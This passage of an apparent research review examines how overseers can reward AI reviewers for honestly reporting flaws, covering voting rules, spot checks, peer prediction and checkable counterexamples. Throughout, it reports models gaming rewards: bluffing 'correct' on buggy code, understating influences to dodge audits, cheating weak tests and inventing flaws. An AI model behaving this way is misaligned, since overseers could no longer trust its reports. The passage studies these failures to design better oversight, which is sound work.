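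The method did badly on some kinds of question, such as tautologies. When asked, for example, whether all real numbers are real numbers, LLaMA-2 7B's score on these fell from 86% to 29%. Goel warns that TruthfulQA consists of questions that models tend to get wrong, so a method that flipped their answers could appear to work. On two more ordinary benchmarks, choosing surprisingly likely answers mostly helped or made little difference.

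*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the surprisingly popular rule itself, along with a majority vote and three rules that used the models' confidence or predictions. Five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters each answered every question 25 times. The questions had two possible answers and came from four benchmarks, covering reading-based facts, common sense, forecasts and expert knowledge. No rule consistently beat taking a single answer. On the forecasts, whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended, every rule did about as well as chance.

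The expert questions were 35 yes-or-no items from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. The opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right on 80% of them. The models were wrong so often that almost any reversal would have worked, so this result is weak evidence that surprisingly popular answers tend to be false. The majority votes of individual models were right on only 9% to 29% of the questions, so reversing them would have given 71% to 91%. The exam's makers had also left out questions that leading models could answer, which makes shared errors likely. As with TruthfulQA, success at flipping answers on such questions gives little reason to expect the same on work where the majority is usually right.

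An appendix to the paper says the surprisingly popular rule brought large gains on Humanity's Last Exam, which contradicts the main text. The figures for individual models support neither view. The rule's accuracy ranged from 2 points below the majority vote's to 5 points above it, differences well within the margin of error for 35 questions. On common-sense questions, the rule beat the majority vote by 4 to 6 points for three of the four models tested, but single answers from those models were more accurate than either method.

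According to Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, the rule fails because there is rarely an informed minority that knows both the answer and how others will go wrong. The models predicted each other's votes well, but this did not help identify the truth. The researchers also gave the models strings of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. The models' choices agreed more often than chance would predict, even though there was no correct answer to know, so shared knowledge cannot be the only cause of correlated errors.

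*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why the surprisingly popular rule can do worse than a majority vote. The paper estimates the models' predictions from how often they agree across many questions, instead of asking for them. Suppose two models are always right and two others guess. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The estimates already predict that the two perfect models will agree, so their agreement doesn't count as surprising and the rule picks the wrong answer. In simulations with two possible answers and four models of differing accuracy, the rule was right 79.9% of the time and the majority 85.1%.

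This situation differs somewhat from the one for which Prelec and colleagues designed the rule. Ai and colleagues' predictions are based on general patterns of agreement, not on the particular question, so they cannot reflect that a specific wrong answer, such as Philadelphia, is unusually tempting.

Ai and colleagues propose an "inverse" rule, which calculates the expected votes as if each model had given a different answer. (Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' reversal simply picks the opposite answer.) The inverse rule beat the majority by 0.5 to 1.1 points on three real data sets. Weighting each model by an accuracy estimated from its agreement with the others helped more on hard questions. When at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option, the majority was right 17.2% of the time, the inverse rule 18.7% and the weighted vote 24.8%. An overseer choosing between a majority and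 a minority may therefore find it more useful to know which models are generally reliable than which answer is surprising.

### How far the findings conflict

The training studies and the voting studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Llama could answer many of its questions before it learned to deceive, and SmolLM3 was usually right even under pressure. In both cases, the reward had to elicit correct answers the model could already give. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models mostly couldn't answer correctly, so a voting rule had few correct answers to draw on. Mytsyk and colleagues accept that their reward would preserve a mistaken belief, as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' results would suggest.

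Training can also use a weaker signal than voting can, because a voting rule has to be right about each question it decides. A reward acts over many questions, so unrelated errors can cancel out, as Wilson and colleagues found for majority votes. A reward that is right only somewhat more often than wrong might therefore still improve a model, unless its errors come from a shared misconception.

It is still disputed whether surprise, or the ability to predict peers, tends to indicate the truth at all. In Qiu and colleagues' study, the relationship between score and correctness was positive or negative depending on the size of the expert and on the subject. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study, the direction of the surprise signal was inconsistent across benchmarks. Mytsyk and colleagues' improvement in accuracy is the best evidence that a reward for surprise can favour correct answers,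 but they did not report separately on questions where most of the 64 responses were wrong, which is where an extra reward for rare answers would matter most to an objector.

None of the studies directly tests a lone correct critic. The participants all saw the same question, and no one had to spend effort looking for a flaw or decide whether to report evidence that only they had found. Researchers could test this by planting a flaw in a program, showing the evidence to one reviewer in ten, and comparing how often that reviewer objects under each reward rule.

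Polls of models could still help an overseer decide which questions to check. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the later conference version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' paper, suggests treating agreement as a possible warning sign that a question needs extra checking, for example by a person or with outside evidence. An objection would then only have to lead someone to check the work, even if it lost the vote.

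## Checking a few objections at random

An overseer who can test some of the work can find out who is right more directly than by comparing reviewers with one another. A spot check is a trusted but labor-intensive test of a randomly chosen report, such as a senior engineer spending a day on one review in twenty. Whether rare spot checks give a correct objector a reason to speak depends largely on what reviewers earn for the unchecked reports.

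### Removing the sure reward for approval

Suppose an approval always earns 1, while an objection earns nothing unless the overseer checks it. A checked objection earns *R* if the checker upholds it and costs the reviewer *R* if the checker rejects it. If the overseer checks a share *q* of reports, a reviewer who gives the flaw a probability of *p* expects to earn

*qR*(2*p* − 1)

by objecting. She gains by speaking only if this exceeds 1. With *q* at 5% and *p* at 70%, it equals 0.02*R*, so *R* must exceed 50. It must exceed 25 if she is 90% sure and 200 if she is 55% sure.

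The stakes have to be this high because they compete with a sure reward for approving. The overseer can remove that reward by paying the same amount *W* for every unchecked report and scoring both verdicts when there is a check, with *R* for a correct verdict and −*R* for a wrong one. Objecting then earns (1 − *q*)*W* + *qR*(2*p* − 1) on average, and approving earns (1 − *q*)*W* − *qR*(2*p* − 1). *W* cancels out, and the difference is

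2*qR*(2*p* − 1),

which is positive whenever the reviewer thinks a flaw is more likely than not. Even with *R* at 1 and *q* at 5%, a reviewer who is 70% sure earns 0.04 more by objecting. It makes no difference how many of her peers approve.

For dangerous flaws, an overseer may want to hear from reviewers who are much less sure. Suppose a checked approval scores 0, an upheld objection scores 4 and a rejected one scores −1. A reviewer who gives the flaw a probability *p* can then expect a checked objection to score 5*p* − 1 on average, which is better than approving if *p* is above 20%.

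### How many checks careful work needs

An advantage of 0.04 may be enough to make a reviewer report what she already knows, but it won't persuade her to spend a day reading. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown worked out how many checks that takes. Their main example is peer grading, in which students grade each other's essays and a teaching assistant regrades some of them. Students receive a constant payment for an unchecked grade and a payment based on agreement with the assistant for a checked one. The minimum check rate is

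effort cost / (expected payment for careful work on a checked item − expected payment for the best effortless strategy on a checked item).

If careful work on an item takes effort equivalent to 1 point of reward and raises the expected reward on a checked item by 10 points, the overseer should check slightly more than 10% of items. At exactly 10%, a student would do equally well by working or guessing. No student's reward depends on the grades other students give, so careful and honest grading is each student's best strategy even if everyone else is lazy. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a system of this kind worked well over three years of a large class.

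Reviewers gain less from careful work when flaws are rare. Suppose a share *f* of submissions is flawed and a reviewer who reads always reaches the right verdict. On a checked item, she scores *R*, while someone who approves everything unread scores *R*(1 − 2*f*) on average, so reading gains her 2*fR*. With *R* at 50, the gain is 10 if 10% of submissions are flawed but only 1 if 1% are. If reading takes effort equivalent to 1 point, the overseer would have to check every item in the second case for the gain to offset that effort.

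Planting known flaws can reduce the number of checks needed. If half of the checked items are flawed, approving without reading scores zero on average, the gain from reading rises to 50, and a check rate of 2% is enough. But reviewers then score best by treating each item as having an even chance of being flawed, so they will object on weaker evidence.

Planted items should also look like ordinary work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 90 people who compared pairs of AI answers. Some of the planted items were ordinary comparisons with a clear answer, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option." People who passed all the planted items were more accurate on the remaining work than people who failed at least one, and the difference was larger with the ordinary-looking items.

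An auditor may not need to check every claim in a report. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes a simulated multi-agent system with a fixed audit intensity of 30%. In that system, testing one randomly chosen claim per audit led to safety outcomes comparable to those of full audits.

### Why adding peer prediction can require more checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that replacing the constant reward for unchecked reports with peer prediction can make things worse, because reporters can coordinate on easily visible features, as mentioned earlier.

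In their model, each reviewer can observe either the quality of the work, which takes effort, or a feature such as its length, which takes none and looks the same to everyone. Any payment rule that depends only on the reports, and works without advance knowledge of how often each observation occurs, pays the same for two sets of reports with the same statistical pattern, even if one comes from careful reading and the other from length. If the effortless feature produces the same pattern as careful reading, reviewers who all report it earn as much as honest ones and save the effort, so they are all better off ignoring quality. The proof shows that such a situation exists for every rule of this kind, but not that it arises in every review.

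The temptation can be large under rules that do well in theory. In the earlier example of the multi-task rule, honest reviewers earned only 0.04 per bonus task. If they objected to every code change longer than the median, they would agree on all bonus tasks and half of the penalty pairs, and earn 0.5.

If the overseer combines such a rule with spot checks, the checks have to compensate reviewers for lost peer payments as well as for effort. Suppose again that careful work costs 1 and gains 10 on a checked item. Honest readers sometimes disagree, so on an unchecked item each earns 2 less than reviewers who all use the cheap feature. Honesty is better for the group only if

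10*q* > 1 + 2(1 − *q*),

which requires checking more than 25% of items instead of 10%. Under output agreement, a lone reviewer who starts reading while the others still use the cheap feature would match them even less often, so persuading her to do it alone takes still more checks.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that peer prediction never lowers the required check rate when reporting the low-effort feature would earn reviewers at least as much as honesty if effort were free and nothing were checked. They show that output agreement, the peer truth serum, the multi-task rule and the robust truth serum all meet this condition under natural assumptions.

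In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu and colleagues reply that this condition assumes the conclusion. When effort is free, checking any positive share of items is enough to make honesty an equilibrium. A peer prediction rule that can't make honesty more attractive than the low-effort feature even then is therefore assumed to be equivalent to checking no items. They also object that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown hold the payment for a checked item fixed. Doubling that payment would halve the required check rate, so the rate is of little use for judging a scheme unless the overseer also considers the cost of the payments.

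Xu and colleagues instead ask what share of tasks an overseer would have to check to motivate reviewers as cheaply as a given peer prediction rule does. They simulated 50 reviewers who shared 500 tasks and were paid by rank. At fairly high effort, output agreement and the peer truth serum did better than checking 60% of the tasks. They did much worse at low effort, when a reviewer's score depends on peers whose reports are mostly noise. But careless reviewers in this simulation answered independently and at random, so they did not coordinate on a feature that takes little effort to spot.

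The two papers therefore disagree mainly because they make opposite assumptions about features that reviewers can judge with little effort. Xu and colleagues accept that such features could be a very strong argument against peer prediction, since people can judge whether an AI answer sounds authoritative more easily than whether it is true. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's assumption seems closer to the truth for AI reviewers, because language models in an experiment by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues agreed more often than chance would predict even about random strings. An overseer who can check some reports should probably give a fixed reward for each of the others.

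### Checking objections more often than approvals

An overseer can also check objections and approvals at different rates. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, study graders who earn a reward only if a teaching assistant checks their grade and agrees with it. They prove that the scheme that requires the least work from the assistant checks the rarer grade more often. If a share *m* of honest reports are objections, the check rates for objections and approvals should have the ratio (1 − *m*) to *m*. A lazy reviewer then expects the same reward whether she always approves or always objects.

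In one of their examples, 80% of assignments are good, graders recognise the true quality 90% of the time, and the reward is 25 times the cost of effort. Honest graders then give a negative grade 26% of the time. The formula gives check rates of about 10% for positive grades and 29% for negative ones, whereas a single rate for all grades would have to be 50%. With three graders per assignment, the assistant must check 18% of assignments instead of 50%. With ten graders, this rises to 23%, because at least one negative grade is more likely.

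Under these rates, a reviewer does better by objecting whenever she thinks the checker is more than 26% likely to agree. The peer truth serum makes a similar comparison with the average objection rate, but uses a peer instead of the checker. With a checker, she can gain even if she is certain that no other reviewer has seen the flaw.

When one objection leads the assistant to regrade an assignment, the scheme doesn't use the result to score the approvers. Scoring them would take no extra work at that point, but it would make approving without reading more rewarding, and Zarkoob and colleagues prove that the assistant would then have to do more work overall. Their results cover only two possible grades and assume that the overseer knows how common each one is.

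Frequent checks have the opposite effect when a check can only lower the reviewer's score. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models which parts of an input had influenced their answers, then tested the replies by changing one part at a time. Errors were penalized, and the best possible score was zero. If the overseer mostly tests the parts that a model calls important, an honest report can be penalized because the tests are noisy. For a part that changes the answer half the time, three tests give even an honest report an average penalty of 0.083. A model can avoid the tests and the penalty by calling nothing important.

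A simulated agent that maximised its score under this rule falsely reported that 36.9% of the parts had no influence. Adding a bonus for each reported part made it exaggerate the influence of irrelevant parts instead. Choosing 10% of the checks without regard to the report restored honesty in about 98% of cases. Five commercial language models followed the same incentives almost perfectly when they could see the expected payoff of each possible report, but much less closely when they saw only a description of the rule.

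The same problem can arise in a review panel. Suppose the overseer pays 1 for an unchecked report, 1 for a checked report that is correct and −1 for a checked report that is wrong, and checks 10% of objections but 2% of approvals. A reviewer who is 70% sure of a flaw expects 0.94 for objecting and 0.97 for approving, so she approves to avoid the check. The overseer can correct this by paying 1 for every report and adding another 1 or −1 if the report is checked. The reviewer then expects 1.04 for objecting and 0.99 for approving.

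Some approvals still need checking, because otherwise nobody will discover flaws that every reviewer missed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related result about training. Auditing only some answers can give an unbiased estimate of how to reduce a model's cheating, provided every accepted answer has some chance of being audited.

### Rare and large payments

In principle, an overseer can halve the number of checks by doubling the stakes. Agarwal and colleagues trace this idea to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the probability and severity of punishment. In their model, an AI system is indifferent between good and bad work when the audit rate equals its gain from bad work divided by the stakes, meaning the difference between the reward for good work and the penalty for getting caught.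 Stronger penalties therefore allow fewer audits, although better work also weakens the auditors' incentive to audit, as described earlier.

High stakes make objecting risky for human reviewers. In the opening example with *R* at 50, a reviewer who is 70% sure of a flaw and objects has a 95% chance of earning nothing, a 3.5% chance of gaining 50 and a 1.5% chance of losing 50. Objecting earns 1 on average, the same as approving, but most people would prefer the sure payment.

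Xu and colleagues point out that overseers can't fine reviewers in most real applications. An overseer could instead pay 100 for a correct verdict on a checked item and nothing otherwise. If 10% of the work is flawed, checking 10% of items gives reviewers just enough extra pay for careful work to cover an effort cost of 1 per item. But careful reviewers then earn an average of 10 per item, ten times their effort cost, and earn nothing on nine items in ten.

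Spreading the risk over many items reduces it, but slowly. Liu and colleagues analyse a bonus that annotators receive if they do well enough on *n* test questions. If annotators' effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as *n* grows. But annotators can respond to a more accurate test by working just hard enough to pass, so the variance falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*).

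Large, rare rewards can also be a problem when training models. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks with a weaker test that the models could cheat, then gave some of the passing answers a stronger test. One standard method divides the correction for a caught cheat by the probability of catching it, so that the average correction is the same as if every answer had got the stronger test. In an arithmetic task where 28% of passing answers got the stronger test, this lowered a caught cheat's reward to −5.94 instead of −0.8.

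The method suppressed cheating, but its accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than that of a fixed-penalty method. The fixed-penalty method tested whole groups of answers, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes. Applying the stronger test to every passing answer gave results within about two points of the fixed-penalty method. The large corrections were therefore right on average, but their randomness seems to have harmed training.

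Some versions of GRPO also limit the effect of a large reward, because they divide each score's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the scores. Li and colleagues prove that in a group of *K* answers, the result can't fall below −(*K* − 1)/√*K*, and it can't rise above (*K* − 1)/√*K* either. In a group of ten, even a very large reward can't count for more than about 2.85.

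This makes the payment rule from the opening example useless for such training. Suppose a model produces eight approvals and two correct objections, and the overseer checks 5% of such groups. In an unchecked group, approvals earn 1 and objections earn 0, which become about 0.5 and −2 after the division. In a checked group, objections earn *R*, and the division gives approvals about −0.5 and objections about 2, whether *R* is 50 or 5,000. Training therefore pushes objections down 19 times for each time it pushes them up by the same amount. Giving every unchecked verdict the same reward fixes this, because the model then learns only from checked groups, where the correct verdict earns more.

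### When the checker misses the same flaw

Spot checks reward a reviewer for agreeing with the checker, who may be wrong. Random mistakes do limited damage, and honesty is still the reviewer's best strategy. If the checker gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time regardless of the work, the gain from careful reviewing shrinks by 40%, and the minimum check rate in the earlier example rises from 10% to about 17%.

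A checker's systematic mistakes can make silence the better strategy. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure she has found a flaw, but the checker recognises flaws of that kind only half the time. If the checker never upholds a false objection, the chance that it upholds hers is 45%. Under the rule that scores both verdicts equally, she does better by approving. More checks or higher stakes don't change this, since they only increase her expected loss from objecting. She would object only if the checker recognised at least 56% of such flaws. Under the rates in the example from Zarkoob and colleagues, 29% would be enough.

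Such blind spots are likely when the checker is a model similar to the reviewers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown assume that trusted reports are noisy but unbiased, and Moya, Thornley and Lin exclude systematic errors from their result. Li and colleagues warn that a strong test with blind spots would push a model toward those blind spots. Reviewers trained with such a checker would likewise learn to approve the flaws it misses.

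Items with known answers are only a partial solution. Liu and colleagues recommend test questions with very certain answers, because a wrong answer to an ambiguous question may not indicate carelessness. To find such questions, they looked for those on which a model trained to predict human preferences was most confident. This leaves out contested items, where a minority is most likely to have noticed something that others missed. Planted flaws don't depend on the checker's ability to find them, but they cover only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

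A checker may also recognise a flaw more easily when someone points it out. If reading the objector's reasons raised the checker's chance of recognising the flaw from 50% to 80%, the objector's chance of a favourable verdict would rise from 45% to 72%, and she would do better to object than to stay silent. But the checker must then be able to tell a real flaw from a convincing description of one that doesn't exist.

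## Objections that carry their own proof

A program can settle some objections without relying on anyone's opinion. If a reviewer reports that a sorting function is broken and attaches a list that it sorts wrongly, anyone can check the claim by running the function on that list. Computer scientists call such checkable evidence a certificate. A reviewer who has one can prove her point even if she is outvoted nine to one and none of her peers could have found the flaw.

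One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but no finite set of tests proves that a program with unlimited possible inputs is correct. An overseer who rewards the verdict "correct" therefore usually does so without proof. A reviewer who has noticed a flaw but may not be able to demonstrate it can collect that reward by keeping quiet about it.

### The price of an unproved approval

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out how large the reward for a proven objection must be to outweigh the reward for approval. They trained single models, with no peers to agree or disagree with. The model reads a program and answers "correct" or "buggy". Answering "correct" earns a reward of *b* whether or not it is true. Answering "buggy" requires a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and earns *r* if a checker confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. They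 call answering "correct" on a buggy program a bluff.

Suppose that the model's counterexamples for buggy programs work with probability *p*. A bluff earns *b* for certain, and an objection earns *pr* on average. If *k* of the *n* answers in a GRPO group for a buggy program are bluffs, an objection scores on average

(*k*/*n*)(*pr* − *b*)

above the group's average. Whatever the mix of answers, training therefore favours objections when

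*pr*/*b* > 1.

For one of the code models, *p* was 0.735, so *r* had to be more than 1.36 times *b* for an objection to earn more than a bluff. With *b* at 0.30 and *r* at 0.388, an objection earns 0.285 on average, slightly less than a bluff, and *pr*/*b* is 0.95. Raising *r* to 0.51 increases the average to 0.375 and the ratio to 1.25.

A human reviewer who cared only about her average pay would make the same comparison for each flaw she noticed. If she had a 10% chance of producing a working counterexample for a very subtle flaw, she would object only if *r* exceeded 10*b*. The fee also gives her less reason to look for flaws. Suppose 10% of programs are buggy, reading a buggy one gives her a working counterexample 73.5% of the time, and *r* is 2*b*. Reading then adds only 0.0735*b* to her average pay, and she approves without reading if that gain doesn't justify the effort.

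### The pull of sound programs

On a sound program, "correct" is the right answer, and training should reinforce it. But the same update also makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs, because at first it hardly separates the two kinds. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes objections to buggy programs more likely only if

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*, where *κ* = *sW*ₒ*c*/(*W*ₜ*b*).

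Here *p̃* is the success rate of counterexamples, weighted toward buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. *W*ₜ and *W*ₒ measure how much the model's verdicts vary on buggy and on sound programs. A program that the model calls buggy with probability *h* adds *h*(1 − *h*), which is 0.25 when *h* is 0.5 and zero when the verdict is always the same. The penalty for wrongly calling a sound program buggy is *c*, which equals *b* in the code task. The term *s* compares how far an update on a sound program shifts the verdict on a buggy one with how far an update on another buggy program shifts it. It is 0 if the model treats the two kinds separately and 1 if it treats them alike.

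For the same code model, *W*ₒ/*W*ₜ was 1.04 and *s* was 0.89, so *κ* was about 0.92. Since *p̃* was 0.67, *r* had to be about 2.9 times *b* for objections to increase from the first step, which is over twice what the simple comparison requires. However, *κ* shrinks during training as the verdicts on sound programs settle. A model trained with *r*/*b* between the two thresholds should therefore bluff more at first and recover later, provided it hasn't stopped objecting by then.

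### What the models learned

In the code task, half of the programs were short Python functions and half were copies with one deliberate change that made them fail a hidden test. The checker ran each counterexample on the function and on a reference solution and compared the results. It didn't run the hidden tests on programs the model called correct, so every buggy program simulated one whose bug the tests miss. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini.

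The researchers also used logic problems in a simple language called Datalog, where a 3-billion-parameter model determines whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The model can prove either verdict, but they deliberately gave the guaranteed reward *b* for an unproved "derivable" so that it would serve the same role as "correct". In a third task, school mathematics, the guaranteed reward went to "I don't know".

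A run counts as collapsed if the model ends up giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the items where the other verdict would be a bluff, and as surviving if it does so on at least 60%. Across seven combinations of task and starting model, no run with *pr*/*b* above 1 collapsed. In the mathematics task at a ratio of 0.78, the model said "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

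The table gives the code results at the end of training, with Qwen first and Phi second.

| *pr*/*b* | Buggy programs called buggy | Sound programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% / 65% | 80% / 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% / 3% | 100% / 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% / 49% | 97% / 94% |
| 2 | 74% / 66% | 79% / 78% |
| 3 | 93% / 87% | 45% / 52% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that Qwen called buggy initially fell to 0%, and Phi's share fell to 7%. Both were still rising when training stopped, so the finding that no code model collapsed at ratios above 1 is based partly on runs that had not levelled off. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained each code model only once at each ratio. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide scores by the group's standard deviation. They calculate that dividing would move the threshold, but they did not test this.

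### Why the check itself matters

Some Datalog runs that started just below the threshold recovered. To find out why, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate, so that the average reward for an objection was the same at the start. At a ratio of 0.95, four runs under the checker fell to 6–48% honest verdicts, then climbed back to 68–85%. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less.

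The checker rewarded only certificates that worked, so the model got better at producing them. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.865, which lifted the ratio from 0.95 to about 1.06. The lottery gave the model no incentive to improve. Honesty in these runs therefore depended on whether objections became more accurate before bluffs crowded them out. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checked runs survived and all nine lottery runs collapsed.

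The checker could win this race only in a narrow band, which started at a ratio of about 0.92 on the easier Datalog problems. On harder problems at a ratio of 0.92, none of three checked runs survived, as a mathematical model of the race had predicted. Those runs still ended with 20% to 47% honest verdicts, compared with at most 0.2% under the lottery. A judge who upholds a steady share of objections without examining the evidence would have much the same effect as the lottery.

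In five Datalog runs above the threshold, 14% to 21% of the items had such low success rates that objecting didn't raise the expected reward on those items taken alone. Honest verdicts on them still fell and recovered together with the rest. This is encouraging for subtle flaws, because it suggests that a model that can prove enough of its objections may keep objecting where it usually can't, unlike a reviewer who decides flaw by flaw.

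### Paying too much for objections

The spillover also runs from buggy programs to sound ones. If *s*′ measures how far updates on buggy programs shift the verdict on sound ones, the model starts to call sound programs buggy when *p̃r*/*b* exceeds

1 + *W*ₒ*c*/(*s*′*W*ₜ*b*).

For both code models, this ceiling corresponds to a *pr*/*b* of about 2.2. Objections increase from the start only if the ratio is at least about 2.1, so the range between the two limits is very narrow. At a ratio of 3, the two models called only 45% and 52% of sound programs correct.

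Averaging the table's two columns suggests that the rewards mostly changed how readily the models objected and did little to improve their ability to tell buggy programs from sound ones. Qwen's average was 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. If one program in ten were buggy, about 84% of its objections at a ratio of 3 would be false. A checker would reject all of these false objections because none could include a working counterexample, but an overseer without a checker would have to read them.

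Unless reviewers can prove both verdicts, giving no reward for an unproven "correct" would be even worse, because it makes the reward ratio infinite. Where they can prove both, it is a good solution. On Datalog, a reward of 1 for any verdict with a valid certificate and 0 otherwise kept the models 90% to 99.5% honest throughout.

The training also has to include correct programs. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen at a ratio of 1.25 on buggy programs alone, it soon called every program buggy. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) saw a milder version of this when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair buggy programs and rewarded it for passing tests. When asked to fix programs that were already correct, the trained model left 19% unchanged, compared with 31% before training. Adding a reward for editing only the lines that needed it raised this to 48%, even though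 the training still included no correct programs. Rewarding objectors for pinpointing a flaw might reduce false objections in the same way.

### Generous pay, then a cut

A model trained with a checker gets better at proving its objections, so a smaller reward can later keep it honest. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend training with *pr*/*b* well above 1 (but below the ceiling), measuring the success rate again, and lowering *r* once the new rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1.

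On the easier Datalog problems, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the reward to a level that would have been a ratio of 0.95 for the original model but was 1.06 for the improved one. Honest verdicts stayed between 89% and 99%. On the harder problems, they first rewarded only valid certificates, which raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77, and then set *r* at 1.39 times *b*. Three runs from this model ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for runs that had used the lower reward from the start. They did not try the schedule on code, where the ceiling leaves less room to raise the reward.

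### What a bluffing model still represents

A model that stops objecting may have lost the ability to recognise flaws, or it may only have stopped reporting them. Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to test which had happened. Before training, they fitted the probe to separate derivable from underivable goals. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed on the easier Datalog problems.

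Given one random goal of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores of underivable goals had shifted so much that the probe, using its original cutoff, classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable, as the models now did. This suggests that the models still represented the distinction and that the reward had changed what they reported. An overseer might therefore use such a probe to rank work for inspection, but shouldn't rely on its original cutoff after training. Nobody has shown that this works for code, and a model can represent a distinction without knowingly misreporting it.

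### Certificates from stronger models

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) found that models often failed to detect errors in faulty programs, even with correct solutions as guidance. Models have since become much better at this. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), Deng, Li and colleagues tested models on 1,046 programs whose bugs the standard tests had missed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered a counterexample for 89% of the programs, and about 86% of those counterexamples worked, exposing bugs in 77% of the programs overall. At that success rate, the simple condition requires *r* to be only 1.16 times *b*, so stronger models may need a smaller extra reward for objecting.

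Deng and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Arbiter, to judge programs. When they rewarded only the verdict, it almost stopped running tests, because 85% of the training programs were faulty and guessing "faulty" was usually correct. They then capped the reward for a correct rejection at 0.20 without a working counterexample and at 1.00 with one. The reward for agreeing with the official tests that a program was acceptable was also 1.00. They added a bonus of 0.10 for a counterexample that broke a program the official tests had accepted, which directly rewards an objector for being right when the accepted authority is wrong. The share of all faulty programs in the evaluation that Arbiter could break rose from 41% to 63%.

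Even for code, strictly requiring certificates leaves some correct objectors unrewarded. Three programmers audited 400 of Arbiter's written diagnoses. Its counterexamples worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the wrong or vacuous ones.

### Flaws that no program can check

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers that are sound, take little effort to run, and withstand attempts to game them exist only in formal domains, such as program execution and the rules of games. When a proof of a true theorem is flawed, for example, the objector has no counterexample to offer and can only name the faulty step, and someone has to judge whether that step is wrong.

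Suppose that a judge upholds a real objection with probability *p* and an invented one with probability *q*. A reviewer who has found a flaw gains by objecting if *pr* exceeds *b*, but a reviewer who has found nothing gains by inventing one if *qr* exceeds *b*. The reward therefore has to satisfy

1/*p* < *r*/*b* < 1/*q*.

If the judge upholds 80% of real objections and 20% of invented ones, any ratio between 1.25 and 5 works. If she upholds 60% of invented ones, the ratio must lie between 1.25 and 1.67, and if she can't tell them apart, no ratio works. Training is likely to narrow the range, because reviewers who are rewarded for convincing the judge will get better at inventing flaws. With a mechanical checker, *q*, the share of invented objections upheld, is zero.

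Asking objectors to name a specific error makes the judge's task easier. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured this on research-level mathematical proofs, using a fairly weak model as the judge. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.68 when it assessed whole proofs and 0.90 when it assessed one proposed error at a time.

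OSVerify, a system by Nie and colleagues, has a model search a proof for errors and then judges each proposed error 16 times. It rejects the proof if any one error is confirmed often enough. With the threshold set to reject at most 5% of valid proofs, it caught 58% of invalid ones, compared with 36% for counting the votes of 16 judgments on the whole proof. Rejecting a proof whenever any of those 16 judgments objected could not keep false rejections below 10%. A lone objection was therefore a good reason to reject a proof only after a judge had examined the specific error. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same proofs.

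OSVerify also found a mistake in an early version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the mistake.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) points out that when only the verdict is rewarded, a model can earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. It addresses this with a second model that checks whether the flaws exist. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) instead rewards a model when the error it names matches one that experts have marked. This makes it harder to earn reward for an invented error, but a model that found an error the experts had missed would presumably lose reward.

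Misleading omissions are harder to prove because the report may contain no faulty sentence. Suppose an AI system reports that a new method won three tests and leaves out seven that it lost. If the log records all ten, an objector can attach the missing results, and a program can confirm that the report omits them. A judge still has to decide whether readers would have drawn a different conclusion. If nobody logged the seven tests, the objector has only a suspicion, and a reward that requires proof gives her an incentive to approve. In such cases, the overseer would do better to reward unchecked approvals and objections equally and investigate a random sample of both.

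## Training models to criticise

When no program can check an objection, the judge depends on critics that find real flaws and describe them accurately. Developers can train language models to do this, but they have to decide what to reward. A critic can reach the right verdict for an invented reason, or find a real flaw that nobody manages to fix.

### From written critiques to planted bugs

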